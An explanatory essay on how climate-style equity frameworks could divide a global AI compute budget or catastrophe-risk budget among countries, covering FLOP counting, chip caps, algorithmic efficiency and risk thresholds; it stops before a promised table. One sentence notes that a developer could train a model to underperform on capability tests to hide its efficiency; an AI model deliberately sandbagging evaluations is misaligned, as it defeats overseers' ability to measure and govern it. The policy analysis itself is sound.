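# Equity frameworks for allocating a global compute or AI risk budget

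## Limits on AI and the problem of dividing them

Some researchers and campaign groups want governments to agree on a global limit on artificial intelligence. Most of them would set the limit in units of computation, because the most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of it and inspectors can measure it far more easily than danger. No such limit is in force. If one ever covered the world's total computation, governments would have to decide how much each country may use. Climate negotiators have argued for more than thirty years over how to divide a limit on carbon dioxide in the same way. The rules they have proposed are called equity frameworks, and each rests on premises about what people are entitled to, what countries owe for their past, or how much countries can give up. Whether those premises hold for AI depends largely on what the limit restricts.

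### Compute, training and inference

People in the field use "compute" to mean both the computation behind AI and the chips that supply it. They count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication, and measure speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that analysts use as a standard unit, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at a precision common in training, so one H100 running at full speed for a year performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP is a tenfold increase.

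AI companies use compute mainly for training and inference. Training is the one-off computation that produces a model, in which software processes a vast body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model for users. A training run has a definite size and end, while inference continues for as long as people use the model, and its total compute grows with the number of users and copies. Most proposals for limits target frontier runs, which are training runs about as large as the largest so far.

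### Run ceilings, aggregate budgets and stock caps

A run ceiling limits how much compute any single training run may use, whoever carries it out. If the ceiling is 10²⁷ FLOP and ten laboratories in ten countries each train one model at the ceiling, the world has used 10²⁸ FLOP and nobody has broken the rule. A laboratory in Texas that trains at the ceiling does not reduce what a laboratory in Lagos may use, so there is nothing to divide, and a treaty can set the same rule for every country. That rule still affects countries unequally, because it binds only those rich enough to reach the ceiling, and a country that trained its largest models before the ceiling took effect still has them.

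An aggregate budget limits the sum of all runs in a period. If the budget, *B*, is 10²⁷ FLOP a year, the first of those ten laboratories uses all of it and the other nine must wait until the next year. Some rule has to decide who goes first, even if it only gives priority to whoever starts first. If a scheme gives each country an entitlement, the entitlements must add up to *B*, so any increase for one country has to come out of the others' entitlements.

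A stock cap limits the number of AI chips that may exist or the number that factories may produce. A worldwide cap, like an aggregate budget, leaves open how to divide the total among countries, whereas national caps already divide it. The United States came close to setting such national caps in January 2025 with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. This export rule let close allies buy advanced chips freely, blocked sales to rivals such as China, and capped sales to most other countries. The United States chose the categories alone, based on its own view of its security, and has since rescinded the rule.

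### The proposals

The oldest relevant draft, a treaty text by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, is more than two years old and is now mainly a precedent. Its central provision would ban the development of AI systems above a compute threshold, which the parties would set. This is a simple run ceiling, so the draft does not need national shares.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to be catastrophic if it comes soon. In late 2025, MIRI published the full text of a proposed agreement to delay it until someone can build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would also have to move any cluster bigger than about sixteen H100s into monitored facilities. MIRI acknowledges that the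 agreement would forgo useful capabilities and give up the American lead. The agreement would therefore sharply redistribute advantage between countries, but it has no formula for doing so because the same ceiling applies to everyone.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for a halt to general-purpose superhuman AI, sets his ceiling a thousand times higher. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes a hard limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute that goes into any model's output, and a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the running model, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s by our own arithmetic. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The countries that host the systems would impose these limits, after the United States and China had each decided for their own reasons not to build superintelligence and had then made an agreement with others.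 Both limits apply per system, so again there is no total to divide. But Aguirre also describes chips that a regulator could license for a fixed quantity of training or inference, after which they stop until someone renews the licence. He proposes using them to switch off a dangerous model. An aggregate budget would need a very similar device to meter each country's use of its entitlement.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes limiting the computation that companies use to deploy AI and letting the efficient ones profit from their savings. It aims to lower emissions and give academics and small firms a better chance. The proposal does set a total to distribute, but the parties are companies, and preventing catastrophe is not one of its aims.

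Among the proposals aimed at catastrophe, only the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), also known as Plan A, really raises the division problem. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and its members present Plan A as a recommendation in the form of a story, not a prediction. In the story, Washington and Beijing act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They temporarily halt new training runs, declare their chips to each other, and then resume training under a limit on how capable the systems may be. Both countries raise that limit simultaneously and by the same amount. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that new chips go only to licensed customers and that each side audits the other's data centres. The planners estimate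 that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of the chips that already exist.

The scenario adds limits on quantity to this ceiling on capability, which is identical for both powers. The two countries agree to let their total production of compute and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. By 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and demand is so high that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes a further step in which governments, worried by the speed of economic growth, hold it to about one doubling a year through "a sort of cap-and-trade regime on compute and robots" and pass the revenue on to citizens. He adds that this is not among the plan's core principles.

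A cap of fourfold growth is high by present standards. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is now growing about 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.4-fold. (The forecast measures capacity in electrical power. Chips also improve, so computation grows faster than that.) The cap would limit growth only in a world where AI and robots were building the factories, as they are in Plan A's scenario.

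Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this growth is the plan's weak point. By his account, total compute rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, run about five times faster. At that rate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would run 25 times faster than if the two countries had never made a deal. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster. The planners propose destroying the new chips if the deal fails. Anyone who doubts that governments would manage this during a crisis has reason to want a much lower total, which would make each country's share matter more.

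Plan A gives allocations but no rule for deriving them. The United States has 5 billion chips, for example, but the story does not derive that figure from population, need or history. The obvious rules give conflicting results. China installs far more industrial robots than the United States but has far less compute, so a cap proportional to existing holdings would favour China on robots and the United States on chips. A cap proportional to population would give China four times the American allocation of both. Each government could find a principle that favours it for each quantity.

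Countries other than the United States and China join as observers without much of a vote, Alexander writes, and agree to follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. He calls this "a nice gesture" and not strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI on its own. Canada and Mongolia get better terms. To make the new chips easy to destroy, the scenario has China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia. A passage reproduced in *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, promises both hosts money, jobs and a stake in the AI economy. Mongolia would receive these benefits because of its location, while Nigeria, with nearly seventy times as many people, would depend on the goodwill of the two signatories.

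Two smaller ideas from the same circle show how a limit on compute can also divide it implicitly. Kokotajlo's wish list for the nearer term includes a rule that companies devote perhaps 80 percent of their compute to customers and at most 20 percent to research and development. Because each company's limit is a fraction of what it already owns, no one has to negotiate national shares, and the right to do research follows the existing distribution of chips. Climate negotiators call entitlements in proportion to present or past use "grandfathering." According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the planners would also consider extending cap-and-trade to consumer chips if output of those chips seemed likely to reach about twice its present level. The total would then include laptops and games consoles, and its division would affect households everywhere.

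### Carbon budgets and the ways to share them

A remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit, from a given date, while keeping warming below a chosen temperature with a chosen probability. Such a budget can be calculated because warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, put the budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, when the world emitted around 40 billion tonnes a year. Whatever one country emits leaves less for the others, as with an aggregate compute budget. Unlike an annual compute budget, however, the carbon budget does not reset each year.

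A resource-sharing scheme divides the permitted total. An effort-sharing scheme divides the reductions needed to reach that total from countries' business-as-usual baseline, which is what they would have emitted with no limit. Suppose two countries with equal populations emit 80 and 20 units, and the limit is 50. If they share the resource by head count, each gets 25, and the smaller emitter has room to grow. If they share the effort, they must divide 50 units of reductions. If the big emitter takes four-fifths of them because it is richer, it keeps 40, and the small emitter must cut its 20 to 10 even though it caused little of the problem. If the big emitter takes all of them, it keeps 30 and the other stays at 20. The outcome depends on the baseline as much as on the rule, which gives every government a motive to exaggerate what it would have emitted. When the limit is strict enough, a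 rich country's share of the reductions can exceed everything it emits. Its entitlement then falls below zero, and it has to pay for reductions abroad.

Most of the climate debate refers to three schemes. Equal per capita shares give every person the same emissions entitlement, so each country's share is proportional to its population. Contraction and convergence, which the Global Commons Institute in London developed in the 1990s, starts from countries' present emissions and moves them to equal entitlements per person by an agreed date, while the world total shrinks. Greenhouse Development Rights assigns each country part of the global effort according to its responsibility-capacity index, which combines its past emissions with its people's income above a threshold.

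### A worked case

Applying all such rules to the same hypothetical limit shows how each would affect AI. The limit used here is a budget of 10²⁷ FLOP a year for all AI training in the world, a figure chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. It happens to equal Aguirre's ceiling, but he would let any number of models reach 10²⁷, while this budget covers all models combined.

The other input is the present distribution of compute, which is very uneven. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the American share of the world's high-performance AI compute at around 75 percent in 2025 and the European Union's at less than 5 percent. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) also gives an American share of about 75 percent, but both figures probably go back to the same counts of large clusters, so their agreement adds little evidence. The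 figures also differ in scope, since the first covers compute hosted in the United States and the second covers compute the United States controls. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, some of it in data centres abroad, so any scheme would have to decide whether a Google site in Finland counts against Finland's entitlement or America's.

The Europe 2031 forecast puts China's share at about 11 percent in electrical power but about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. The worked case uses 5 percent, since its budget is in FLOP. None of these estimates gives a separate figure for India or Nigeria. The share left after the United States, China and Europe is between 9 and 15 percent, depending on the figure used for China, and it has to cover Japan, the Gulf states, Canada and everyone else. The table therefore uses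 placeholders of 1 percent for India and zero for Nigeria.

| | Share of world population | Share of AI compute | Part of a 10²⁷ FLOP budget at the present compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 75% | 7.5 × 10²⁶ |
| China | 17% | 5% (11% by electrical power) | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| India | 18% | 1% (assumed) | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| European Union | 5.5% | 5% (slightly less) | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Nigeria | 3% | 0% (assumed) | 0 |
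| All others | 52.5% | 14% (remainder) | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

We calculated the last column, which shows what pure grandfathering would give. The compute shares count all AI chips, including those used for inference, so they are only a proxy for shares of training. On these figures, the United States has about sixty times as much compute per head as China and twenty times as much as the European Union. The EU's share of compute almost exactly matches its share of population, so a rule of equal shares would hardly change its position. This is relevant when European governments take a view on such rules. The gap between the United States and the rest is likely to last. Europe 2031 forecasts that the United States will still hold a little under 70 percent of compute in 2031.

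A budget of 10²⁷ FLOP a year is tiny compared with what existing chips can perform. About 32,000 H100s running continuously would use it up. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors report that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had an estimated 100,000 newer chips at work by December 2025. Even if each were no faster than an H100, the site could exhaust the world's allocation in under four months. In Plan A, the American cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, which could in principle perform about 160,000 times the budget every year. Multiplying the budget by a thousand would leave each country's percentage unchanged, but it would affect whether a small country's allocation is big enough to train anything useful.

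## What to count: operations, chips or effective compute

Negotiators could write shares in operations performed, in chips held, or in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The worked case above set the budget in FLOP but took each country's share from counts of chips. China's share came to 5 percent by computing speed and 11 percent by electricity use. A government that expected its entitlement to follow present use would push for whichever measure gave it the larger share.

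### Operations

Lawmakers already use FLOP, but only to identify models for closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such thresholds as a way of deciding which duties apply to which companies. Crossing a threshold gives a company more obligations but does not limit how much compute it may use.

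Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended training compute as a measure partly because developers can estimate it early and outsiders can check it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the EU also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe two ways to calculate it. The first multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they reach. The second estimates it from the model's size and the amount of data it processed.

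The Commission's guidelines give a worked example of each method, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025). In the hardware example, 370,000 hours of H100 time come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which assumes the chips run at about half their peak speed. In the other example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) processes 3.3 trillion tokens (fragments of words), which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. That is six operations per parameter per token, about two to make a prediction and four to compute the correction. An inspector who has both sets of figures for the same model can check whether they agree.

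Rough figures are good enough for a legal threshold, since most models fall well above or below it, but they are much less adequate for a national account. If the United States performed 10²⁷ FLOP in a year and reported 7.5 × 10²⁶, the unreported quarter would equal the grandfathered entitlements of all other countries combined. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the existing threshold rules includes an independent technical way to check what developers report.

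The treaty would also have to define an operation. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and fewer bits mean less precision but more speed. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and about twice as many at 8. If the treaty counted raw operations, a laboratory that switched to 8 bits would use up its allowance twice as fast on the same machines. If it converted everything to 16-bit equivalents, each 8-bit operation would count as half, even though the lost precision does little harm in much of today's training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025; the MIRI draft) counts both ways and takes the higher figure, so a developer cannot shrink its total by changing the number format.

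Deciding which operations belong to training is harder. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge dataset. The AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Erben and colleagues would count every operation that contributes directly to the model's parameters unless a specific exclusion applies.

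If an agreement caps compute per training run and defines a run narrowly, developers can split training into stages and declare each one a separate run. Scher and colleagues therefore set a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on any further training of a finished model, including models that predate the agreement. An aggregate budget closes this loophole because every stage draws on the same total. Developers could still cheat by leaving a stage out of the accounts, for instance by running it on a small cluster that nobody inspects.

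Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, complicates national compute accounts. The EU guidelines count the original model's compute toward the small model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). That works for a threshold, but in a budget it counts the same operations repeatedly. Suppose an American company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, and then an Indian company and a French company each distil it. The accounts would show more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the world had performed little more than 10²⁶. If the treaty counted only the compute used for distillation, India and France would get a strong model for a small fraction of their entitlements. Countries without leading laboratories would want that rule, and countries with them would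 probably resist it.

The choice of whether to count inference involves the largest amounts of compute. Developers now improve answers by letting a model work longer on each question, and they use finished models to produce training data for new ones. Erben and colleagues observe that pre-training compute predicts capability less well as a result. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and none attaches obligations to inference. If a budget also left out inference, laboratories could avoid counting a good deal of the work that improves their next model by recording it as inference.

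If the budget counted inference as well as training, most of it would go to serving users, because a widely used system's total inference can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. An American data centre that answers questions from Brazil would then use part of the American allocation for Brazilian consumption. Climate negotiators have had a similar dispute over factories that make goods for export, and exporting countries would rather count the emissions against the importing countries.

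### Chips

Chips are physical objects that a handful of companies make, so inspectors can count them. In the MIRI draft, governments would register the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number of the chips in every sizeable cluster, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors could confirm the number of chips in a building without examining a company's code.

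But chips differ in speed, so a cap needs a common measure. Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent, which they define through a chip's total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip performs each second, in trillions, doubled because each step is two operations, then multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Its speed roughly doubles when the bits halve, so its TPP is about the same whether it is measured at 8 bits or 16.

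TPP leaves out memory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that a chip that computes quickly but receives data slowly wastes much of its speed. Manufacturers can also design around whatever the treaty omits. Nvidia built its H20 chip for China while the United States was limiting exports by processing performance. The H20's TPP is about 15 percent of an H100's, but it moves data to and from memory faster, which matters a great deal for inference. Under a cap in H100-equivalents, a country could hold nearly seven H20s in place of one H100. Scher and colleagues add a separate memory limit to their definition of a cluster, to stop people from spreading one large training run over many small sets of chips.

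Even a perfect measure of chips would give only the maximum rate at which they could compute. The worked case's figure of about 32,000 H100s is the yearly budget of 10²⁷ FLOP divided by what one chip can perform in a year at peak speed. One H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second at 16-bit precision, which over the 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year comes to about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP (our own arithmetic).

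No operator keeps its chips at peak speed all year. At 50 percent utilisation, the same budget requires about 64,000 chips. At 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, it requires 32,000 again, because the doubled speed makes up for the idle time.

Negotiators who wanted to enforce the budget through a stock cap would have to guess utilisation in advance. If they allowed 64,000 chips and the owners ran them at 80 percent, the owners could perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP without breaking any rule. The cap therefore favours countries with reliable power, skilled operators and enough customers to keep the chips busy. It also sets no yearly limit on a single project. A country could run all its chips on one model for three years, or keep spare chips and switch them on during a crisis.

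Limits on chip stocks can still slow a forbidden training run. At 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, the sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would take 7.3 days to reach the draft's monitoring threshold and two years to reach its ban threshold.

Electricity is another possible unit, since large data centres are hard to hide and their power draw roughly indicates their size. If entitlements followed present use, China would prefer watts, because its share is larger in watts than in H100-equivalents. But if entitlements followed population, it would prefer H100-equivalents, because each watt it received would produce less computation than a watt in the United States.

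### Effective compute

GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but does better on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The reason is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Under a budget measured in training FLOP, the better model would therefore use up less of OpenAI's allocation.

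Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of capability was falling about threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. The Safety Report gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

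A newer estimate shows why the range is so wide. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, mostly at the research institute Epoch AI, put 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* by the formula

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, comparing small and large versions that shared the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168) each year, or about six.

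Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. The two older LLaMA generations imply yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, while LLaMA 3.1 implies twentyfold. The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it, so their full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold a year. When they considered only the models with the best algorithms, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of threefold to fortyfold.

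If governments freeze the 10²⁷ FLOP budget for three years and efficiency triples yearly, the same number of operations will provide 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much effective compute at the end as at the start. The table gives our own calculations for other rates and the FLOP budget that would hold effective compute constant at each.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after three years | Budget that would cancel the gain |
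|---|---|---|
| None (low end, Ho and colleagues) | 1 times | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 3-fold (2024 estimate) | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6-fold (central estimate, 2025) | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 50-fold (high end, 2025) | 125,000 times | 8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

In the last row, sixteen H100s could use up the world's yearly budget in six days. This evidence is too imprecise for a treaty to fix a schedule in advance, so some body would have to revise the total as it learned more. The European Commission can already update the AI Act's threshold without a full vote in Parliament. That threshold will probably rise, because it is meant to single out the most advanced models and training runs keep growing. But a budget meant to hold capability steady would have to fall. Writing entitlements as percentages would help, because cuts to the total would then leave each share unchanged.

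Progress might be slower under a cap because researchers need compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) observes. There is also evidence that many past gains depended on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Even with estimates from other papers added, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grew as the researchers used more compute. But their results for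 large models are extrapolated from small ones, and progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and they would restrict research on algorithms as well as training.

These findings also mean that countries with equal FLOP can have very unequal effective compute. Suppose the United States and India each receive 10²⁶ FLOP, and American laboratories are one year ahead at the threefold rate. The American allocation is then equivalent to 3 × 10²⁶ Indian FLOP. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a country with a small allocation is at a further disadvantage, because some of the best methods give their full benefit only in large runs, even when everyone knows them.

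Negotiators could instead divide effective compute equally. Out of the combined 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the United States would get 5 × 10²⁵ and India 1.5 × 10²⁶. This unit favours countries that are behind, so it gives every government a reason to look further behind than it is. Inspectors can count chips, but algorithmic efficiency is harder to verify because the best algorithms are trade secrets. They could try to infer efficiency from test scores, as Ho and colleagues do, but a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests. Alternatively, the United States might offer to publish its methods and keep its half of the FLOP. India would catch up, but the two countries' total effective compute, measured at India's current efficiency, would rise from 4 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which defeats the purpose of a cap.

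### Conversion factors in climate policy

Climate negotiators needed a common unit too, because countries emit several greenhouse gases. They convert each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would trap as much heat over a chosen period. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but mostly disappears within a couple of decades, so a tonne of it counts as about 81 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years but only about 28 over 100 years.

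Suppose one country emits 130 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, mostly from coal, and 1 million tonnes of methane, while another, with large cattle herds, emits 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 3 million of methane. Measured over 100 years, the coal country is the bigger emitter, with 158 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent against 144 million. Measured over 20 years, the cattle country is the bigger emitter, with 303 million against 211 million. If a treaty asks the bigger emitter to cut more, the choice of period decides which country that is. Governments have settled on 100 years for their official reports, but physics alone does not determine that choice.

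Negotiators who count effective compute must similarly choose the scale at which to measure an algorithm's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding level. If the budget were measured in LSTM-equivalent FLOP, a country that used 10²⁵ FLOP on transformers would count as having used either 7.9 × 10²⁵ or 2.9 × 10²⁶. The climate conversion is easier because a tonne of methane has the same effect whoever emits it, and scientists publish its properties.

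New Zealand, where farm animals produce a large share of emissions, has avoided some of the conversion between gases by setting a separate legal target for methane from farming and waste. A compute treaty could likewise keep separate accounts for pre-training, later training and inference. Governments would then not have to agree how much inference equals one unit of training, but they would have three totals to divide. Countries with many users and no large laboratories would care mainly about the inference account.

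## What it would mean to have a budget of risk

FLOP, chips and effective compute are proxies for what worries governments, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. A treaty could limit that chance directly by setting a risk budget. Governments would agree on the highest total probability of catastrophe that AI activity may impose on the world in a given period, then divide it. The example used here is 1 percent a year, chosen for easy arithmetic. The treaty would also have to define a catastrophe, since a 1 percent chance of killing a million people is a very different limit from a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

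Two countries that each use 10²⁶ FLOP use the same amount of a compute budget, but they would use different amounts of a risk budget if only one country's model could help terrorists make a weapon.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated risk, in likelihood and severity, that a company or regulator will accept from a single decision, such as a company's release of a model. Like a run ceiling, it binds each developer separately. If every developer may impose a risk of 0.1 percent a year, a hundred developers can together impose about 9.5 percent without any of them exceeding the threshold.

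Some writers on AI already use the phrase "risk budget" for the risk of a single developer or system, rather than for risk divided among countries. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats one developer's tolerance for risk as a budget to divide across capabilities, so a company keen on coding skills might accept more risk of cyberattacks and less of something else. *CENTRY* (2026) divides one system's allowable risk among its datasets, hardware and models.

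### Why a carbon budget can be divided

According to the IPCC, each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide likely warms the planet by 0.27 to 0.63 °C, with a best estimate of 0.45 °C (reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Transient Climate Response to Cumulative CO2 Emissions*). Because the relationship is nearly linear, a million tonnes adds roughly half a millionth of a degree, whether it comes from a power station in Lagos or one in Texas.

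No thermometer could detect so small a change, but nobody needs to measure it directly. Inspectors count the fuel a country burns, and a single conversion factor, the same for every country, turns tonnes into warming. If the true factor is 0.63 rather than 0.45, everyone's emissions do 40 percent more damage, but each country's share of the damage stays the same.

To divide AI risk in the same way, negotiators would have to measure each country's risk, or infer it from something countable such as compute. The countries' risks would have to add up to the world's total, and a unit of compute would have to carry the same risk whoever used it.

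### Measuring small probabilities

Regulators in other industries set numerical limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For a member of the public, British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and her co-authors report acceptable yearly probabilities that differ by a factor of 100,000, from 10⁻⁶ in a British rule on transporting dangerous substances to 10⁻¹¹ in a Swiss rule for fixed installations and tunnels.

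A budget of 1 percent a year is very loose by these standards. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person would face a yearly risk of dying from AI 100 times the level British regulators call unacceptable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, says many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2.1 percent a year, or about twice the example budget. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs AI's economic gains against extinction and accepts a one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28 percent. The example budget would allow more than three times that risk every year.

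AI companies have not supplied risk figures that a treaty could use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on how well they set a risk tolerance. Meta did best with 22 percent, and almost all the others scored below 10 percent. xAI names a severity for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage), but no company expresses its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. A government that wanted to allocate entitlements in proportion to present risk would therefore have no record of that risk.

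Koessler and her co-authors explain why such figures are hard to produce. There have been few incidents, so estimates rely on models and expert judgement. Companies know what their systems can do, but governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A company that needs a low estimate to proceed also has an incentive to produce one. Even the expert survey's pooled judgements agreed with forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten. If a developer's declared 0.1 percent were too low by that factor, that developer alone would use up the global budget.

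National shares are smaller still. Nigeria has about 3 percent of the world's people, so its equal per-person share of a 1 percent budget is 0.03 percent a year (our own arithmetic). Observers would need about 10,000 years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that Nigeria was within its share. Any faster method would rely on a model or a panel of experts, and another government could dispute either.

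Space agencies have tried something close to this. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, feared that spacecraft would carry microbes to Mars before anyone could look for life there. By 1969 it had limited the probability of contaminating a planet during the period of exploration to 1 in 1,000. According to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, nations then received fractions of this probability. Tennen's *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* (2002) describes how each nation split its fraction among its own missions. *Planetary Quarantine*, by Hall, a NASA official, lists the American allocations. Each of the two Viking launches to Mars got 1 in 10,000, so together they had a fifth of the world limit. Only space-active nations received a percentage, according to Sterns's *The Scientific/Legal Implications of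 Planetary Protection and Exobiology* (1999).

To check a mission, engineers multiplied the number of microbes on board by the probabilities that a microbe would survive the journey, reach the surface, get loose and grow there. Tests and crash data could inform most of these numbers, but there was little scientific basis for estimating the chance of growth on Mars. Estimates between 1964 and 1978 varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude, so whether a lander met the limit could depend on whose estimate was used. In 1984 COSPAR gave up the overall limit and sorted missions into categories by destination and type, each with its own precautions. Ten years later it decided that landers carrying instruments to look for life on Mars had to meet Viking's sterilisation standard, while other landers could follow looser rules.

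Koessler and her co-authors recommend a similar arrangement for AI. Companies would use risk thresholds to help decide which capabilities should trigger which safeguards, then rely mainly on capability tests, which are easier to carry out. An agreed level of risk would shape the rules, but no country would hold a share of it.

### Adding up the risks

COSPAR's scheme did get one thing right about small probabilities, which is that they add up if they are independent. Chamberlain (1967), in *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model*, set out the reasoning for a planned Mars mission at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. If *Q* is the limit and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of contamination by each route, the mission must satisfy

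(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ) ≥ 1 − *Q*

When every *p* is tiny, their products are negligible, and the condition becomes *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ≤ *Q*. American rules for rocket launches also add risks together. Regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 in a million on their combined risk.

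If ten AI developers each impose an independent risk of 0.1 percent, their combined risk is 0.996 percent, just under the simple sum of 1 percent. Adding the risks is inaccurate when they are large. Ten developers that each impose an independent risk of 10 percent have a combined risk of about 65 percent, while the simple sum is 100 percent.

The risks are probably not independent, however, because AI developers use similar designs, similar data and one another's published methods. Suppose each developer's 0.1 percent is the chance that a training method they all use has a hidden flaw. Either all ten systems fail or none does, so the total risk is 0.1 percent, however many developers there are. The table gives our own calculations for ten developers at 0.1 percent each.

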